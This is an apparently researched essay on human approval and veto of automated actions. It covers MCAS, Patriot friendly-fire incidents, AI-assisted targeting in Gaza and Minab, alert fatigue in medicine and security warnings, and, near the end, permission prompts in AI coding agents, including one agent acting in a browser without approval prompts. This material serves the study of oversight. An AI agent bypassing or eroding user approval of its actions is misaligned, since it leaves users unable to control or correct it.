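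After the crash, the French authorities made the change mandatory. The NTSB (1994) wanted US regulators to go further and require the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode if the pilot applied a specified force. But an accidental push could then disconnect the autopilot during an automatic landing in fog. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey had complained that automation could be both too easy and too difficult to override. Nagoya is a strong argument for treating a hard, sustained push as an objection, but not for treating every touch as one.

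### A function that came back after five seconds

Twenty-four years later, the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its larger engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer. MCAS acted without the pilots' consent and without notifying them, and Boeing had left it out of their manual. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

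On October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the flight recorders show. If the pilots did nothing, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine or ten seconds. They could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

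The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes before they failed to keep up with its last few inputs. Each override worked only temporarily. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to set two cutout switches, as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer required. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. As at Nagoya, the most natural way to resist the automation didn't disengage it.

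Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognize the movement and take "immediate action." Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to trim against the first MCAS input about 12 seconds after it started, though the captain may have pulled on the column sooner.

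The NTSB mainly criticized Boeing for testing pilots on a much easier problem than the accident crews faced. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A pilot facing all these alerts could reasonably respond to the wrong one first. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can produce before they assume that the pilot will respond correctly. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents Boeing gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

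The fault that caused the automation's error also made that error harder to diagnose. In the window model's terms, F was lowest for the actions that most needed checking. Designers of any veto window therefore can't assume that response times measured with a clean signal will apply in service.

The failure was survivable, since a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the Lion Air accident and reached their destination. The captain set the cutout switches, moved them back, and set them again when the problem returned. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but they left the stabilizer in a nose-down position that required constant force on the column. The recorder data suggest the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then made one more input. The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not include an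 analysis of the accident pilots' actions, so they neither clear nor blame the pilots.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can be switched between management by consent and management by exception. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can override the system by aborting the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything at that altitude during a nuclear attack would be hostile, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

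John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to handle each step. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about relying on the automatic mode, but couldn't persuade the developers he spoke to.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in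 self-defense, killing both airmen.

The ministry's account doesn't specify the mode, but it describes the battery's crew as making the decision and launching the missile, which sounds more like consent than exception. In either mode, the crew had few ways to check the computer. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through another battery. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering types from all over the world and not only those Iraq had.

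Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody.

After that, commanders wanted targets checked again before firing, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A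 launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

The standby setting was an improvised form of management by consent, but it had a serious flaw because the act of approval wasn't recognizable as one. The director gave an order to get ready, and carrying it out allowed the machine to fire. Olson's pilots made a similar but milder mistake when they approved a new runway without knowing that this would also delete altitude restrictions.

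### What the Patriot reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. However, the board found the system poorly suited to this war. Its largely automatic protocol made sense for a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

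Of eleven US engagements, nine were right and two were wrong, which gives rough odds of 4.5 to 1 that an engagement was right. Under the window model, automatic fire on unchecked tracks was therefore better only if a wrong shot did less than 4.5 times as much harm as a missed missile. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, the odds would have been 100 to 1. The case for automatic fire depended heavily on how many missiles the enemy launched, which the crews couldn't know in advance. The real odds may have been worse than 4.5 to 1, because the count leaves out any false tracks that crews rejected.

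Under the model, automatic fire may still be justified even at those odds, because a ballistic missile that hits a crowded barracks can kill far more people than an aircraft carries. After the second incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

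Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the problem to earlier decisions. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training hardly changed in response. Crews learned drills by rote, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a 12-year focus on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

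Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. There is good evidence for this, and it fits the drone experiments in which operators came to accept the computer's proposals automatically. He later doubted whether any training could be adequate for supervising such a system, a judgment based on long experience with one weapon. But he accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot.

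A similar mistake happened at sea in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Having more time to intervene doesn't help much if the person who can intervene hasn't understood what is happening.

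*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that certification should come before the contract because designers largely determine the conditions for oversight before a weapon enters service. The Patriot case only partly supports this. Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode was a design choice, but the missing codes, the rote training and the misleading use of standby came later, and certifying the hardware would not have prevented them.

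### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

When software helps choose targets, a person usually has to approve each strike, so the strike doesn't go ahead if that person does nothing. In *Lavender*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported how this worked in Gaza, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding the system about 90 percent accurate.

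Mueller and Lozito's airline crews usually took longer than that to answer a message about a new radio frequency. But the content of the check matters more than its length. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers or people who shared a militant's name. Most of these would also be men, so an officer who checked the sex of every target would still miss nearly all of these errors.

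The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives.

These statements only partly contradict each other. The officers described what they did in practice, and analysts could have skipped independent verification under pressure even though the military's rules required it. The dispute over what Lavender is matters less for consent, because an analyst can approve an entry from a database as carelessly as a prediction from a model. The officers had direct knowledge, and several gave similar accounts, but they were few and outsiders cannot question them. Records of how long each approval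 took and how many targets analysts refused would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while a CNN report carried by KEYT gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults killed.

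US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture. It identifies which unit could best strike a target and suggests how. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war.

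Very little about the strike is officially established. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Inquirer (2026), officials told reporters in March that an initial military inquiry pointed to a US strike and probably an intelligence error. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime.

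Press reports disagree about the role of AI. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI, but according to the article, the unreleased review reportedly cites reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. But officials told The New York Times in March 2026 that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but no published finding contradicts it.

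The reports agree much more about the outdated intelligence. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance between the school and a naval base, and public sources showed that the site was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

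David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, the strike required human approval, and Minab was a failure of management by consent. But Petraeus was not reporting a finding, and nobody has published how long the person had to decide, what was on the screen, or whether they could easily have asked for more information.

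Approval may have been nearly useless even if reviewers had plenty of time. As Semafor notes, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared recent images with older ones. If the approver and the software both relied on the same old record, the approver lacked the independent information assumed in Douer and Meyer's model, and reviewing the recommendation would only have confirmed it. This would be true whether the recommendation came from an AI or a typed list.

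The pace of the strikes could still matter, because comparing images takes time and staff. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An automatic check against public maps, which some experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, might well have flagged the school. Such a check would help only if someone had the time to investigate the flag and the authority to take the target off the list.

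### Responsibility, authority and blame

David Woods, Sidney Dekker and colleagues (2010), in *Behind Human Error*, call the mismatch that worried Billings a responsibility-authority double bind. An organization holds people responsible for an outcome while limiting their power to affect it, whether formally or in practice.

The idea doesn't formally fit any of these cases very well, because somebody nearly always had a way to stop the machine. The Nagoya pilots could have disconnected the autopilot, the 737 MAX pilots had cutout switches, and the Patriot operators could abort a missile in flight. In practice, the idea fits the 737 MAX best, because Boeing relied on the pilots to stop a function it hadn't told them about, within seconds, while other alarms sounded. The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado had a minute and the power to wait, but almost no evidence that waiting was right.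 In Gaza, the officers could refuse a target, but by their account they had neither the time nor the instructions to find a good reason to.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame after it fails, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

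The F/A-18 incident is the best match. An Army board recommended officially reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably didn't know they were shooting at an aircraft. A military investigation traced the incident to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 Washington Post article by Thomas Ricks reproduced in the AI Incident Database. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold them responsible. But the director had given the order that released the missile, and better knowledge of the system's mode would have prevented the incident.

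Elish's idea is a useful warning about where blame may fall but not a reliable predictor, and the other cases fit it less well. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. The Nagoya commission criticized the pilots at length but also blamed the aircraft's design and Airbus's handling of the software change. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

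At Minab, the software could become the crumple zone, blamed for people's failures. Saying that the AI did it is convenient for anyone who failed to update the record, ignored a warning or cut the staff who might have caught the mistake, just as saying that a human made the final call is convenient for a software company. Both explanations can be true without identifying who could have found out in time that the building was a school.

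## Approval when requests are frequent: medicine and computer warnings

The Israeli officers described approving one target after another, but nobody outside the army can measure how their checking changed as the list grew. Hospitals and phones provide better evidence, because hospital software logs every warning a doctor dismisses, and researchers can send a dangerous request to someone's phone and see whether the owner refuses it.

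Billings worried that consent would become perfunctory, and frequent requests make that likely. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests a day, 1 percent of them harmful, and a proper check takes 15 seconds. Checking them all takes 50 minutes and finds two harmful requests, or one for every 25 minutes of work. A programmer whose coding agent asks before each command may have to do a similar amount of checking to find each harmful one.

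### Habituation, neglect and overload

Consent fatigue can arise in at least three ways, which look the same in a log of approvals. One is habituation, in which a repeated stimulus draws less and less attention. The operator may intend to check every request but stop taking in the words because the 200th box looks like the previous 199.

Rational neglect is a decision, although the operator may never put it into words. In the example, checking is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful action saves more than 25 minutes of trouble. Approving everything and fixing two mistakes a day makes sense if the harmful requests only put files in the wrong folder, but not if they could poison a patient. However, the person who spends the 50 minutes checking is often not the person who would suffer the harm, so neglect can be rational for the operator but terrible for others.

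An overloaded operator doesn't have time to check every request. If other work leaves 20 minutes a day for requests, the operator can check 80 of them, which will include, on average, 0.8 of the two harmful ones. The other 120 have to wait or go through unchecked.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Changing how requests look may counteract habituation, but it doesn't give operators more time to review them. Hiring a second operator relieves overload but won't make either operator think checking is worthwhile.

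### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software can check it against the patient's other medicines and interrupt with an alert if the combination is dangerous. The doctor can then change the order or go ahead anyway. Medical researchers call going ahead an "override," which is confusing here because the doctor is approving an action, not stopping one. Unlike in a cockpit, the human proposes the action and the computer issues the warning, but clicking to dismiss the alert is still a form of consent.

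Doctors dismiss most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average dismissal rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90 percent.

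One exception is a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, of which physicians accepted 71 to 78 percent, with the highest share in the emergency room, according to *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*. The most common alerts there concerned single doses above the maximum and major drug interactions. A doctor can verify and correct an excessive dose in seconds, which may explain part of the difference.

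Many dismissals are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers three years of drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors dismissed 60 percent of 24,849 alerts. The researchers examined 496 of the dismissals and judged 68 percent appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. If that proportion held for all dismissals, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 percent of all alerts, or about 4,700. This estimate is rough because the sample came only from the 62 prescribers who dismissed alerts most often.

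In other studies, estimates of how many dismissals are mistakes vary widely. O'Sullivan and colleagues found figures from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US review of patient safety practices, found that the type of alert largely determines whether dismissing it is appropriate, so a single average for all alerts would mean little.

### Why a high dismissal rate doesn't prove fatigue

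A doctor can dismiss an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where physicians dismissed 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. The physicians' most common reason, given for 33 percent of dismissals, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did what they said, about three in five dismissals were informed consent. But a tired doctor might pick "will monitor" because it is the quickest way to close the alert, and the log doesn't show whether any monitoring followed.

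Some alerts are wrong or reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appeared by accident when an outpatient provider opened a patient's record. Another, about suicidal thoughts, relied on diagnoses in the general problem list instead of the reason for admission. Staff who dismiss such alerts are not necessarily inattentive.

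Doctors at one health care provider were selective about which painkiller alerts they accepted. The alerts concerned patients with a genetic variant that slows the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory drugs, which raises the risk of side effects. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 63 percent of 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had a previous drug of this kind on record and 96 percent for the remaining patients, a figure calculated from the published counts. The doctors were evidently not responding by reflex. They probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again, which may or may not have been medically sound.

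Doctors also accepted between 60 and 66 percent of these alerts every year, even though the number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024. That is encouraging, but 612 a year is fewer than two a day for the whole organization, so few doctors can have seen them often enough to tire of them.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a definition of alert fatigue that a hospital could use to tell whether it had the problem. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one had such a measure, which was just the number of alerts. Only three reported whether dismissals were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often people respond appropriately, establishing a baseline, and looking for a large, lasting decline that other causes don't explain.

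A decline in responses to alerts over time is a much better test of fatigue than the dismissal rate. A doctor who correctly dismisses 90 percent of alerts on the first day and still does so a year later isn't fatigued. But we couldn't tell the cause from the decline alone. Ray and colleagues mention overload, desensitization and distrust as possible mechanisms. Distrust is close to rational neglect, but a person who distrusts a system may ignore it even when checking would be worth the effort.

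They also cite an earlier study in which fatigue probably wasn't the reason doctors dismissed alerts. Interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate dismissals but not the highest dismissal rate overall. Tired doctors would probably dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. Perhaps these doctors underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. If so, the hospital should make the severity clearer, and removing alerts could do harm.

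### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

Hospitals have tried to reduce fatigue by switching off alerts of little value, but the dismissal rate is a poor measure of whether this works. Suppose doctors dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts a month, and the hospital removes 500 that they always dismissed. This saves the doctors time, but it also lowers the dismissal rate from 90 percent to 80 percent (400 of 500) without making them check the remaining alerts any more carefully.

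The 2024 review found that doctors still dismissed most alerts after adjustments had greatly reduced their number. The Harvard practices had also screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and their dismissal rate was still 60 percent. That is low compared with other studies, but it does not show that the remaining alerts were useful.

The results for patients are more encouraging. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted medication alert systems are associated with fewer medication errors and fewer injuries from drugs. These systems do more than reduce the number of alerts, so the benefit may come partly from better information in the alerts that remain. Few researchers have studied whether alert fatigue ultimately leads to injury, and only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

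### Security warnings and the brain

Research on computer warnings provides more direct evidence of habituation, because researchers can measure attention itself. Anderson, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed images of warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply with repetition, and dropped less for images of ordinary software. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a related study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop as early as the second viewing. People habituated less to a warning that kept changing its appearance, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

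Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded that people habituate to warnings because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless. The brain scans support this conclusion with respect to attention, but they can't rule out that many people also deliberately decide warnings aren't worth reading.

In a single scanner session, people see far more warnings in an hour than most see in a week. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore tested 15 people on five consecutive days. They showed each person 40 different warnings four times a day for three seconds each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, while a scanner and an eye tracker recorded the response. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

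Although the participants had to rate the severity of each warning, and so had a reason to look, the average number of places where their eyes rested on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed.

### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues then tested whether this loss of attention affected what people did. They built an app store and asked students to download, try out and rank three apps on their own Android phones each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app required. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Others would let the app charge purchases to the student's credit card, delete photos, record sound at any time or sell browsing data. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that required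 one of these four, quizzed them to make sure they knew the list, and pretended to have no connection with the store.

The 102 students who took part for long enough saw 7,248 permission warnings, about five per student per day. At the start, they refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76 percent.

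This experiment separates the mechanisms unusually well. Five warnings a day are too few to overload anyone, and changing a warning's appearance doesn't affect how likely an app is to be harmful, so the 21-point difference between the groups is probably due mostly to attention. The remaining 11-point decline is harder to explain. The students may have become habituated to the changing warnings too, or they may have noticed that nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app, which would have been a reasonable lesson because the apps were in fact safe. Forgetting which permissions were dangerous doesn't explain the decline, because at the end the students still rated the risky ones 6 out of 7 for concern, compared with 2 for the harmless ones.

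In the study's statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7 percent if the warnings looked the same and 1.2 percent if they changed. The average student saw about 71 warnings, and 71 reductions of 2.7 percent would lower a refusal rate of 87 percent to about 50 percent, close to what happened. An operator with 200 requests a day would see 71 before lunch, though habituation might not progress at the same rate per request when requests come so close together. Breaks help, and in the model the odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high for a warning that came after a break of a day or more.

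Vance and colleagues summarize earlier online experiments which found that habituation can make people miss a change in the content of a request. In one, after seeing a dialog box many times in quick succession, only 14 percent of participants immediately noticed that its message had changed. In another, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third. People can miss a harmful request in the same way, because it appears in the usual box with different words.

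People may be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two of them in the field, in which people's habituation to everyday notifications carried over to security warnings that resembled them. This effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different action. Operators will therefore pay less attention to a request to approve something dangerous if it appears in the same box as software updates.

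### A new plan every 30 seconds

In the drone experiments described earlier, operators mostly dealt with events as they came up. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) instead varied how often the automation prompted the operator. Each operator supervised several simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. A computer could produce a new plan within seconds, but it prompted the operator to consider one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or try to modify it. If the operator ignored the prompt, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan.

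More frequent prompts increased operators' workload and worsened their performance. Operators who generally followed the prompts did better than those who ignored them and replanned at their own pace, though this may be partly because more capable operators found it easier to keep up.

At least a third of the operators had ignored the fixed schedule, so Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators change how often they were prompted in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. The interval between prompts still started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but operators could set it anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 participants flew three 15-minute missions, one with each starting interval.

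With the dial, workload no longer differed between the three conditions. Participants used it in 62 percent of the missions, usually to slow down rapid prompts or speed up slow ones. Some apparently got bored waiting two minutes. But the starting value strongly influenced where they left the dial. When the interval started at 30 seconds, 12 of the 29 participants never changed it.

Performance still suffered when the prompts started out frequent. Participants found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the starting interval was 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it was 45 seconds. This is puzzling, because the starting interval made no detectable difference to how often they opened the tool for comparing plans. Perhaps the prompts, which came with a sound, distracted people even when they didn't respond.

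A single best replanning rate is also hard to identify because more replanning can help with one goal and hurt another. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that operators with higher replanning rates destroyed more targets but tracked them less well.

These experiments are good evidence about overload but much weaker evidence about habituation or neglect. The sessions were short, and the researchers measured mission success, not whether operators caught bad plans. An operator who accepted every plan without reading it could have scored well if the plans were good.

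### Remedies for frequent requests

The best-supported remedy is to ask for approval less often and choose the requests more carefully, since medication errors fell with targeted alerts and people performed better with slower prompts. In the example with 200 requests, suppose a filter approves 150 automatically and sends the other 50 to the operator, including 90 percent of the harmful ones. Checking every request sent to the operator then takes 12.5 minutes instead of 50, or about 7 minutes per harmful request found instead of 25. The filter lets one harmful action through every five days. An operator who caught only 55 percent of the harmful requests, like the students with unchanging warnings, would let through more than four in that time. But a filter that approves the wrong requests can easily do worse than a tired person, and nobody reviews the requests it approves.

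There is also good evidence for changing the appearance of requests, from a field experiment that randomly assigned people to the two kinds of warning. The effect lasted three weeks but might not last for years. Operators must also make some effort to find the relevant words in a box that keeps changing. Changing the appearance makes most sense for requests that have to remain frequent.

Designers can also ask only about irreversible actions. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests are of this kind. The operator could spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. Harmful actions among the other 180 would go ahead, so somebody would have to notice and reverse them. Clare and colleagues' simulation used a version of this rule, in which the vehicles could swap tasks among themselves without approval but the operator had to approve every weapon launch. However, the researchers didn't compare it with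 a system that asked about everything, so the case for the rule rests mainly on reasoning about the operator's time and the harm from mistakes. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that important requests should look different from routine notifications.

The evidence for grouping requests is also indirect. In the same simulation, operators approved a list of tasks for the whole team instead of sending out each vehicle for each task. If the operator in the example received 20 groups of ten requests and took 40 seconds to check each group, the work would take about 13 minutes. But nearly one group in ten would contain a harmful request, and the operator would have to find it among nine harmless ones. Grouping probably works best when the requests are similar enough that an unusual one stands out, and when the operator can refuse it without refusing the rest.

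Planted test cases are a proven way to measure checking, but it is uncertain whether they can improve it. The risky permissions in Vance and colleagues' study were planted, and without them the researchers would have seen only students installing apps. The cases didn't keep the students alert, even though 37 percent of the warnings they saw were risky. But nobody told the students when they had missed one. Prompt feedback might help, especially against rational neglect, because missing a test would then have a consequence for the person who skipped the check.

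Reviewing two planted requests a day would take the operator in the example 30 seconds. After 20 working days, an operator who had caught 32 of the 40 would have a true detection rate between about 65 and 90 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but far more informative than a log of 4,000 approvals. The system would have to block the planted actions even if the operator approved them. The planted requests would also have to resemble real mistakes closely enough that operators couldn't learn to spot them and approve everything else without checking.

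## Permission prompts and interruption in AI agents

The operator with 200 requests a day was an invented example, but a programmer who uses a coding agent can easily get that many. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Some agents also operate a web browser or other programs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts in the company's coding agent required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

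Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code and chooses a command, which the program shows to the user for approval. If the user approves, the command runs, and the agent uses the result to choose the next one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

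Users can reduce the number of prompts by approving a whole class of actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Users of either agent can also turn the prompts off and interrupt the agent if they see something going wrong.

Approving each action is management by consent, since nothing happens if the user doesn't answer. Approving a class of actions is consent in advance, as when a Boeing pilot selects a lower altitude before the aircraft reaches the descent point. Unlike the pilot, who approves one descent to a known altitude, the user approves commands that the agent hasn't written yet. Turning the prompts off is management by exception, usually with no time to veto a command before it runs. Many agents run a command as soon as they choose it, so by the time the user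 has read it, the user can only interrupt the agent or undo what the command did.

Undoing actions works better with coding agents than in aviation, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 percent of about a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible, though Claude itself estimated this from the context of each action. If that figure is roughly right, a user who gets 200 permission requests a day would get fewer than two if the agent asked only about irreversible actions.

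*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents show users a preview of the plan, ask them to confirm risky steps, and let them interrupt, pause or take over. A preview gives the user time to object before the agent acts, but only to actions included in the plan.

Some products offer less control than this. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked for approval at least sometimes. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operated a browser on a remote computer, and they found no way to approve or refuse its actions there, including opening Gmail.

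### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and the August 2026 announcement reports 97 percent. Neither gives the number of prompts behind its figure.

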